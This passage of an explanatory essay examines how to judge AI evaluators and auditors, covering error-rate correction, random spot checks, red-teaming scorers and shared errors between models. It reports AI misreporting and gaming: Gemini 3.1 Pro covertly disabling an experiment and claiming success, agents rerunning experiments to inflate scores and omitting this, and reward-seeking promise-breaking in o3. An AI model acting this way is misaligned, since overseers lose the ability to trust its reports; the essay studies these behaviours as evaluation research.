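| 80% | 0% | 21.3% |
| 80% | 5% | 16.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 15% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 10% | 11.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 7.8% |

When most verdicts are correct, an auditor's false-alarm rate matters much more than its catch rate. If 900 of 1,000 verdicts are correct, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds nine false accusations, while raising the catch rate by one point adds only one correct one.

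Sometimes the company only needs to know whether the judge meets a standard. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the measured one. If the vendor had promised an error rate of at most 5%, this auditor should flag at most 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 13.5% of verdicts. It flagged 17%, but whether that is enough to show that the judge misses the standard depends on how precisely the company knows the auditor's rates.

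To measure those rates, the company needs verdicts that people have already marked as right or wrong. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 such labels. The company would need more than 200 for an interval that narrow. If it tested its auditor on 100 wrong and 100 correct verdicts from an earlier project, and found a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, their formula would give an interval of about 0% to 17% for the judge's error rate. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot and then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most, which here would be on correct verdicts.

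### When nobody knows the auditor's error rates

If the company knows nothing about the auditor's error rates, it can't infer anything about the judge's error rate from the 170 flags. Chen and colleagues prove that the judge's true error rate could then be anything from 0% to 100%. An auditor that flagged 17% of verdicts at random would produce about 170 flags whether the judge was always right or always wrong. Assuming that the auditor is at least as likely to flag a wrong verdict as a correct one doesn't help, because random flagging satisfies that assumption.

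Knowing the auditor's minimum quality is enough to calculate a range for the judge's error rate. If the auditor catches at least 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the judge's error rate must be between 7.8% and 21.3%. It is 7.8% if the auditor catches every error and has a 10% false-alarm rate, and 21.3% if the auditor catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms.

A company without human labels might measure the auditor by using the judge as the answer key. In the simplest version, the company treats the verdicts being audited as correct. All 170 flags then count as false alarms, so the measured false-alarm rate is 17%, and the formula returns an error rate of zero for the judge, whatever the true rate is.

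A version that looks more respectable also fails. Suppose the company takes 1,000 verdicts by other models, 500 right and 500 wrong, and asks the judge being tested which are which. The judge is wrong about 10% of each group, and its mistakes are independent of the auditor's. The judge therefore approves 450 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones. The auditor flags 45 of those right verdicts and 40 of the wrong ones, or 85 out of 500, so its false-alarm rate again appears to be 17%. The auditor also flags 365 of the 500 verdicts that the judge rejects, so its catch rate appears to be 73%. The formula then gives (0.17 − 0.17) / (0.73 − 0.17) = 0, so the judge appears to make no mistakes.

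The same procedure can make the judge look worse than it is if the mix of verdicts is different. If 900 of the 1,000 verdicts are right and 100 are wrong, the auditor's measured rates become 45% and about 11%, and the estimate for the judge is 18%. The company would report 0% or 18% for a judge whose error rate is 10%, depending on which verdicts it used.

Some methods try to replace an answer key with assumptions about how errors arise. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates a model's error rates from its repeated verdicts, assuming that the model accepts good items more often than bad ones. One small model in the paper's tests barely met this assumption, accepting about 88% of the good items and 79% of the bad ones. A majority vote of that model's repeated verdicts would approve most of the bad items.

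Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that the pattern of agreement among three judges can reveal all their error rates without any labels, while two judges are generally not enough. This works only if each judge does better than chance and their mistakes are independent. In one simulation where the judges' mistakes were related, the method estimated an agent's success rate at 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. That error is small, but a critic can't tell its size from the verdicts alone, and so needs outside evidence about how closely the judges' mistakes are related.

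### Error rates measured on something else

Even properly measured rates may not apply to the judge being audited. The company's auditor might have caught 80% of the errors in last year's verdicts because they were easy to spot, and this year's judge might make different ones. Other AI judges may also tend to accept those errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated one judge's wrong answer in 58% of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected by chance.

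Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had succeeded. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. A single average rate would therefore be wrong for any agent whose records are unusually long or short. In a partly simulated contest between four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts.

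Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with biology exam questions. When Mistral Large judged answers from Qwen 2.5, the rates at which it accepted right and wrong answers differed by 38 percentage points. For answers from Gemma 3, the gap was only 9 points. The correction divides by this gap, so a gap of 9 points makes any error in the other figures about eleven times larger. In one comparison, applying the rates measured on one model to both led to a confident conclusion that the weaker model was better.

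Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the disputed cases themselves. Suppose the company's staff check 80 of the 170 flagged verdicts and 120 of the 830 unflagged ones, choosing at random within each group. They find that 38 of the 80 flagged verdicts (47.5%) and 3 of the 120 unflagged ones (2.5%) are wrong. The estimated error rate is 0.17 × 47.5% + 0.83 × 2.5%, or about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. Using the same 200 human checks to measure the auditor with verdicts from an earlier project gave a range of 0% to 17%.

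This estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about how good the auditor is. If the auditor's flags were random, the estimate would still be right on average, but less precise. In the contest between four agents, random checks of this kind kept the largest bias below 0.3 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a small set of trusted labels with many cheap ones from an AI judge, while setting limits on how bad the judge can be.

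A sound critique must therefore meet a fifth condition if nobody has confirmed the auditor's accusations one by one. The critic must know how often such accusations are right and how many errors the auditor misses, based on checks of comparable verdicts made without relying on the auditor or the judge being evaluated.

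## What does a successful search for failures show?

The company chose its 1,000 pairs before the auditor saw any of them, so if 100 of the verdicts are wrong, the judge's error rate on those pairs is 10%. A red-teamer looking for the judge's failures writes its own inputs, tries them on the judge, drops the ones the judge handles well and keeps working on the rest. If it finds 100 wrong verdicts, they don't give the company an error rate, because that number may depend mostly on how long the red-teamer searched.

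### Whether a judge can fail, and how often it does

One confirmed failure is enough to show that an AI judge can fail. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that a judge picks the worse answer whenever both answers are limericks. That would refute a vendor's claim that style never affects the verdict. But if customers never submit limericks, the failure doesn't affect the error rate in ordinary use.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw this distinction for red-teaming of chatbots. Red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof", which needs only a good example, or it can produce a success rate, which is a claim about a population. They argue that researchers should define that population before reporting a success rate, by stating what counts as a failure, what attackers are trying to achieve and what resources they have.

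For ordinary use, the population might be every comparison the judge made last month. Staff can draw a sample from the log and check the verdicts. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the judge errs less than 1% of the time. The sample has to be random, because staff who pick out interesting cases are searching for failures again rather than estimating how often they occur.

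A good reason to search for rare failures is that random samples usually miss them. If a judge makes some mistake once in 10,000 comparisons, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Rare failures matter more when somebody gains by causing them. If a contest awards prizes based on the judge's scores, some contestants will look for ways to fool the judge. It is then useful to estimate how often a contestant with a given budget would succeed, which requires giving each contestant a fixed number of attempts.

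The number of attempts can matter more than the method of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison between two ways of getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests. The newer method succeeded on 89% of requests and the older one on 31%, but the newer method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the older method generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to one between two-year survival on one medical treatment and three-year survival on another.

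They also tested an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any special attack. They put 160 plain requests to it 50 times each and counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88%, although the two studies used different judges. Some of the requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering it wasn't a failure.

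### How a search multiplies a scorer's mistakes

Few teams can afford to have people read 10,000 outputs, so researchers usually have an AI model decide which attempts succeeded. "The scorer" below means this model, not the judge under attack.

Suppose a red-teamer makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 produce real failures. The scorer flags all 10, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, so it reports about 110 failures, of which about 100 are false. False reports also outnumbered real ones among the company's 170 flags, but here the ratio is ten to one because real failures are much rarer.

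| How often the scorer misfires | Failures reported | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 510 | 2% |
| 1% | about 110 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 20 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 11 | 91% |

The effect is even stronger when a single success on a request is enough. If a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, but a scorer wrongly reports a success on 3 answers in 10,000, independently each time, then after 10,000 attempts at each request the scorer would have reported at least one success on 95% of the requests. A red-teamer that uses the scores to choose its next attempt can make this worse, because it cannot distinguish false successes from real ones and may end up producing more and more false ones.

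The critique undermines itself most clearly when an AI scorer decides which attacks succeeded. Suppose the 10,000 attempts are attacks on the company's judge, and the company relies on such a scorer to announce 110 ways to fool an AI judge. The scorer is also an AI judge and was given the same strange inputs. If such inputs confuse AI judges in general, many of the 110 are probably the scorer's own mistakes. BiasScope avoided this problem by relying on JudgeBench's labels.

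The 110 disagreements between the scorer and the judge would prove only that one of the two errs on at least 0.55% of inputs that a red-teamer designed to be difficult.

### What people found when they rescored the attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human check of a scorer called StrongREJECT. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models, using 100 harmful requests, and used StrongREJECT to pick out the harmful outputs. The attacks were on chatbots rather than judges, but the scorer's role was the same. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs it had picked, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

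Raters judged only 1,437 of the outputs, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake, since it also reports fewer outputs at higher ratings.) Even 22% may be too high, because the raters counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, whether or not its instructions would have worked.

The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of its flagged outputs that people had confirmed. In the example they highlight, the attack with the highest success rate before the correction had the lowest afterwards. That attack relied most on repetition, with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

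That correction suits requests with a single flagged output. If a request has several, only one has to be genuine for the request to count as a success. If 22% of flags are genuine, independently of one another, five flags on the same request give a 71% chance of at least one real success. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs before counting a request as a success. But the scorer may be wrong about all five for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one flag would.

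In the result that gives the paper its title, four other AI judges rated a selection of these outputs, half of them harmful, and did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge correctly rated 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. These figures apply to outputs that a scorer has flagged. Every harmless output in the selection had already fooled StrongREJECT, and the easy refusals that make up most of a red-teaming log were missing, so the researchers had in effect searched for hard cases. The result matters a great deal for red-teaming, but it doesn't measure how often AI judges are wrong overall.

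Scoring errors can also make two equally good systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of all attacks and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the scorer detects 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly counts 16% of its successes as failures. For the second system, those rates are 90% and 30%. A critic who ranked two judges by how easily a red-teamer fooled them could make the same mistake.

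### How auditing tools confirm what they find

Anthropic's research produced Petri and Bloom, two widely used tools for automated searches. Both use an AI judge to score the results, so the same difficulties arise.

Petri is a tool for exploration. According to Anthropic, its AI judges score simulated conversations, and people then review the most concerning transcripts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* likewise describes an agent that produces many suspicious transcripts, which a human must then read. Human review removes false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the AI judges missed.

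Petri's scores do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios on every model tested, and three judges from different companies scored each model's 362 transcripts. Anthropic advises readers to compare the scores with one another and not to read much into their absolute size, which depends on the "largely arbitrary" number of scenarios that could bring out a given behaviour.

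*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measurement. A researcher specifies one behaviour, the tool generates many scenarios that might produce it, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. One of the first four behaviours measured was a model's tendency to favour itself when making decisions, a familiar fault in AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 did the scoring, so an AI evaluator provided evidence of bias in AI evaluators.

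To check the scores, the researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 possible judges with the human labels. Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same ranking as the human labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 0.75. Opus agreed with the human labels most often on very low and very high scores, which helps when the result depends on a threshold.

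That is good agreement, but it probably makes Opus look slightly better than it is. Picking the best of 11 judges on only 40 transcripts favours one that got lucky, and the researchers had refined their prompts by studying these two models' mistakes. A rank correlation also measures only the order of the scores, so a judge could rank every transcript correctly and still score many of them a point too high, which would push some over the threshold of 7.

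The other check used faults that the researchers had planted. They instructed models to show one of ten quirks, hid those instructions from the judge, and compared the results with those of ordinary models. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is encouraging, though a model told to behave oddly may be easier to catch than one with a subtle fault of its own. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows the true rate of a behavior in real models.

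Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, keep their examples of misbehaviour separate from their rates of it. They used Petri to look for serious misbehaviour in simulated workplaces, then read the transcripts themselves and published them. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an experiment it had objected to and reported that the run had succeeded. Readers can verify from the transcript that the model did this in the simulation.

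To estimate how often this happens, Lynch and colleagues ran the same scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5, itself one of the 12, classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and the other ten models in none. Even if GPT-5.5 classified every run correctly, 11 of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%. Lynch and colleagues had also developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn against using the rates to rank models, because another model might have failed as often in a scenario adapted to it.

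The rates also do not carry over directly to real work. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Petri's third version, which now includes Bloom, has an add-on meant to reduce this problem. Anthropic says the add-on runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in actual use.

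### Auditors with something to gain

Everything so far assumes that the auditor and the scorer make honest mistakes. But if a company trains an auditor by rewarding it for every flaw it reports, the auditor may report more flaws without finding more real ones. DeepSeek had a related problem with its proof grader, which could earn full reward while inventing flaws.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models side with whoever grades them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking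 a promise to a supervisor.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These models were not working as auditors, so the experiment doesn't show that auditors invent flaws. To test whether they do, the company could train two copies of its auditor to hold opposite beliefs about whether graders reward long lists of flaws, and have both review the same verdicts. If one copy flags far more than the other, the number of flags is a poor measure of the judge's reliability. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might not work as well, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise this as a test.

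A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a new training method. When they struggled, both reran nearly identical experiments, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own reruns at all. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but people had to check every result to find the omissions.

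Lynch and colleagues report a more direct kind of dishonesty, in which models in some simulations mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Companies can also have a stake in the results, such as when a developer tests its competitors' models. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, partly so that others will see Petri's results as neutral.

Findings that staff can check themselves remain valid even if the auditor is dishonest. These include the mistaken verdict on the answer with 398 and any contradiction between two verdicts in the company's own log.

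A successful search for failures does not support claims that depend on what the auditor left out. An auditor trying to discredit one of two equally good judges could report only true findings but search that judge for longer without disclosing it. An auditor trying to protect a judge could report a few small faults and omit the worst one. Planting known errors would expose this only if the auditor couldn't tell them from the judge's real ones.

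The company can reduce the risk by leaving fewer decisions to the auditor. Staff can choose the pairs, have software record every attempt, and check a random sample of the verdicts that the auditor didn't flag. Full transcripts helped Epoch AI's researchers see that both agents knew the reruns would inflate their scores.

A critic who relies on a search must therefore meet a sixth condition, which is to claim only that the judge can fail in the ways the search has confirmed. To say how often the judge fails, the critic needs a random sample from a stated population, a full count of the attempts, and confirmation that doesn't depend on the scorer that guided the search.

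## What if the auditor shares the judge's errors?

An auditor may catch most of the mistakes that other models make but miss those of the company's judge, because it would have made the same ones. How many it misses depends on whether their errors are independent, meaning that the auditor is equally likely to get an item wrong whether or not the judge did.

Suppose the judge and the auditor answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, the auditor's 20% error rate also applies to the judge's 200 mistakes, so both are wrong on 40 questions. But if they were trained on similar material, both might be wrong on 150.

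| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 750 |
| Only the judge wrong | 160 | 50 |
| Only the auditor wrong | 160 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 150 |

With independent errors, the two models disagree on 32% of the questions, and about 6% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong (40 out of 680). With shared errors, they disagree on only 10%, and about 17% of the agreed verdicts are wrong (150 out of 900). The judge is wrong 20% of the time in both cases, but it looks much more reliable when the auditor makes the same mistakes.

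Shared errors affect the auditor's flags less than its approvals. Because the two models make equally many mistakes, the judge is wrong in half of their disagreements in both columns. If the auditor is more accurate than the judge, sharing errors makes its flags more reliable. For an auditor with 100 mistakes, 69% of the flags would be right if its errors were independent of the judge's, and 86% if the judge had also made 80 of those mistakes. If the auditor is less accurate than the judge, sharing errors makes its flags less reliable.

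Shared errors mostly hide the judge's faults, so they weaken evidence that the judge is reliable more than evidence that it is unreliable. Mistakes that staff have confirmed still count against the judge. But if a vendor cites the auditor's failure to find mistakes as proof that the judge is sound, that evidence is much weaker than it seems.

Shared errors also make the correction for an auditor's error rates unreliable. If the company measured this auditor on verdicts by an unrelated model, it would find a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Applying those rates to the 100 flags in the right-hand column gives an estimated judge error rate of (0.10 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), which is below zero. Someone might round that up to zero and conclude that the judge makes no errors, when it is wrong a fifth of the time. On this judge's verdicts, the auditor's catch rate is 25% and its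 false-alarm rate is about 6%, which give the correct estimate of 20%.

### Why models make the same mistakes

An auditor and a judge will inevitably share some errors because some questions are hard for everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as likely reasons that language models share errors. It found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Forecasting exaggerates these correlations, though, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

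Multiple-choice questions are a better test, because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The rate was especially high for models built from one another. A Llama model that handles images gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only model 97% of the time.

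More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. One possible explanation, which *Three Ceilings* (2026) builds into an economic model, is that progress removes each system's individual mistakes faster than the ones systems have in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether shared errors affect judging. They put 8,707 questions to 39 models twice, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled those of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

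All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed a correlation, not a cause. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as people rely more on AI evaluators.

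### When the auditor resembles the system under test

The auditor can also flag correct verdicts as mistakes if it shares errors with the system whose answers the judge is marking. Suppose the company's judge marks a chatbot's arithmetic, and the chatbot is a smaller version of the auditor. Both wrongly calculate 17 times 24 as 398. The judge correctly rejects every answer that relies on this result, and the auditor flags each rejection as a mistake. The auditor would not flag a worse judge for accepting those answers.

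Kim and colleagues saw a related effect when they marked models against another model's answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the model that supplied the answers, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the supplied answer was wrong. For the same reason, an auditor that is weaker than the judge could mark the judge's correct verdicts as errors.

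Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, studied search results using 97 queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, for which human assessors had already rated many of the results. For each query, seven rankers based on language models reordered the same 100 documents. The researchers also made a "perfect" ranking by sorting those documents by their human ratings, and several damaged versions of it by swapping good results with bad ones.

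On the 2019 queries, the perfect ranking scored 0.89 out of 1 under human ratings, and the model-based rankers scored between 0.67 and 0.75. When Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the documents, the perfect ranking scored 0.86 and the model-based rankers between 0.88 and 0.95. Balog and colleagues conclude that AI judges are biased towards rankers that use language models. An auditor with this bias would rate a judge as unreliable for agreeing with the human assessors.

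The reversal is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. The researchers had sorted one ranking by the human ratings, so those ratings were bound to favour it. Gemini's ratings also raised the score of BM25, an older keyword method that uses no language model, from 0.51 to 0.71, about as much as they raised the scores of the model-based rankers. Gemini and the assessors may simply disagree about which documents are relevant. Gemini also did not seem to favour AI-written text. When another Gemini model rewrote the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the new versions as more relevant.

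### Judges that become parts of the systems they grade

A system can also resemble a judge because its developers built the judge into it. Dietz's *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* describes search systems that use an AI judge to reorder results or filter training data. People who check the results often find real improvement. But when the same judge, or a similar one, then evaluates the system, the score partly measures how well the system has copied the judge.

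Dietz observes, tongue in cheek, that if we defined the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 would get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine. Developers can exploit this circularity deliberately. Balog and colleagues mention a TREC competition entry, discussed by Clarke and Dietz, that was built to do well under a publicly known AI judge. It came 5th in the automatic evaluation and 28th when people judged it.

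Results from testing a judge can go out of date even if the judge never changes. People may confirm that the judge agrees with them about today's systems, but developers will then build it into new systems, where its mistakes are harder to see. Dietz argues that using several judges or varying their instructions won't prevent this, because developers can build those safeguards into their systems too. This is a serious problem for a public leaderboard that runs for years, but less so for a single audit, because developers can't optimise against an auditor they don't know about.

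Evaluators can also drift when each one learns from the last. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that having models evaluate models repeatedly can add uncertainty if nobody checks the results against people or the task itself. Suppose the company trains an auditor that matches human verdicts on yes-or-no items 95% of the time. Every year it trains a replacement on the previous auditor's verdicts, and each replacement matches its predecessor 95% of the time. If the mismatches fall at random, the fifth auditor matches people only about 80% of the time, although every yearly comparison showed 95%. Perfect copying would prevent this drift, but the fifth auditor would still make all of the first one's mistakes.

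### Is self-preference a bias?

Errors overlap most when a model judges its own answers, since whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. But a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference alone doesn't show that a judge is unreliable, though critics often cite it as evidence.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found this problem when ten judges scored their own selections and those of other models. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and its scores for others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The paper found no significant self-preference on average after adjusting for quality and for two judges that gave inflated ratings. However, the judges varied a good deal, so some may still have favoured themselves.

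*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about medical answers. For each judge, the researchers compared the rank it gave its own answers with the ranks that other judges gave them, and every judge favoured itself to some extent. The result depended heavily on the measure. Terra, a GPT judge, gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, by 0.75 points, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. Terra may score all answers harshly, but its own slightly less so. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, but its answers were so weak that it still ranked them above only 30.2% of competitors.

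Comparing a judge with other AI judges carries the reverse of the risk that Kimi's case suggests. If the other judges all wrongly mark down some good feature of Terra's answers, Terra will look biased toward its own answers even when it scores them correctly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has a similar weakness, because it measures self-preference against "gold" judgments from three other language models. An error common to those three could make an accurate judge appear to favor its own answers.

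Questions with known answers are safer, and some of the work reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses them. Even then, a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may just find the question hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers equally bad answers from a model of similar ability. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answers to correct ones 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answers to correct ones 35% of the time. Only the extra five percentage points count as self-preference. The rest is ordinary bad judging, though it would also support a critic who says that the judge is unreliable on these questions.

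### Do auditors from other companies help?

Choosing an auditor from a different family, meaning one that another developer built separately from the judge, may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted was similar, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs. With another type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

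The benefit is small because two evaluators can make the same mistake by coincidence, and changing families does nothing about that. Gorbett and colleagues give the standard formula for how often both are wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term, p₁p₂, is the overlap that independent errors would produce. In the example with 150 shared mistakes, ρ is about 0.69. If the judge and the auditor each err 20% of the time and ρ is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of items. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2%, while halving the auditor's error rate with ρ still at 0.36 lowers it to 6.3%. A more accurate auditor may therefore be more useful than one whose errors are less correlated with the judge's, although some of the gain will disappear if, as Kim and colleagues found, accurate models share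 more errors.

Adding more auditors helps less than people might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

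effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of the items were ambiguous, so the majority of people may not always have been right. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

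Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found that all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of the questions. A standard statistical model based on their average pairwise correlation predicted about 0.1%. The prediction was still too low when the group was limited to one model per developer.

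Weaker models may be more useful as auditors than rival leading ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

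Adding these judges did not always improve the majority vote. On the same 400 pairs, the mixed group of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety questions, the mixed group did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. A weak model could still be a useful auditor if staff check its flags, because it only has to catch some mistakes that the judge misses.

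Faulty answer keys may account for some of the overlap between accurate judges' errors. If three good judges all reject the "correct" answer, the label may be wrong, as happened with the physics problems that Astra solved. Faulty keys can't explain all of the overlap, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' errors even on simple factual statements with hardly any labelling mistakes.

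Which models make different mistakes also seems to depend on the task. In Kohli's test, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from what they should have been on 62 tasks, and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's deviations and Gemini's, while those of several other leading models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. To find an independent auditor, a company therefore has to compare the auditor's mistakes with the judge's on the kind of item it cares about, rather than choose by brand name.

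That comparison requires known answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that nobody can identify an error common to all judges from their scores alone. Suppose three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three judges may have overrated it. The scores are the same in both cases. Shared errors can be large. In *Wrong Together* (2026), language models simulated people's answers to questions, and 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all of them.

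Using a stronger AI model as the reference for true quality may not solve this. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes by the reference model look just like an error that all the judges share. If it wrongly gives the answer a 5, three accurate judges will all appear to have overrated it. A second reference can correct for this if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first reference and the judges. That is more plausible for a program that checks answers exactly than for another language model.

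Critics who use several auditors should also be careful not to treat each vote as independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare answers to sets of 100 questions, and tested whether one group of answers was significantly better. Treating each set's 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a significant result for 79% of the sets, but treating each question as one observation did so for only 52%. Reports of the same mistake from ten auditors may therefore be little more convincing than reports from two.

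The seventh condition for a sound critique is that the critic must use cases with known answers to check whether the auditor shares errors with the judge or with the system under test. If the auditor shares the judge's errors, its failure to flag a problem is weak evidence that the judge is right. If it shares the system's errors, staff need to confirm the problems it flags before anyone attributes them to the judge.

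## If the auditor is in doubt too, does the argument go in circles?

Suppose the company announces that AI evaluators in general are unreliable and cites its auditor's findings as evidence. The auditor is itself an AI evaluator, so a manager who believes the announcement should stop trusting the auditor's findings. But without those findings, the manager has no reason to distrust AI evaluators, including the auditor. The findings then count as evidence again, and the same reasoning repeats.

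The company could avoid this by limiting its conclusion to one judge and one task. A critic who wants the general conclusion needs a different solution.

### An old problem about reason

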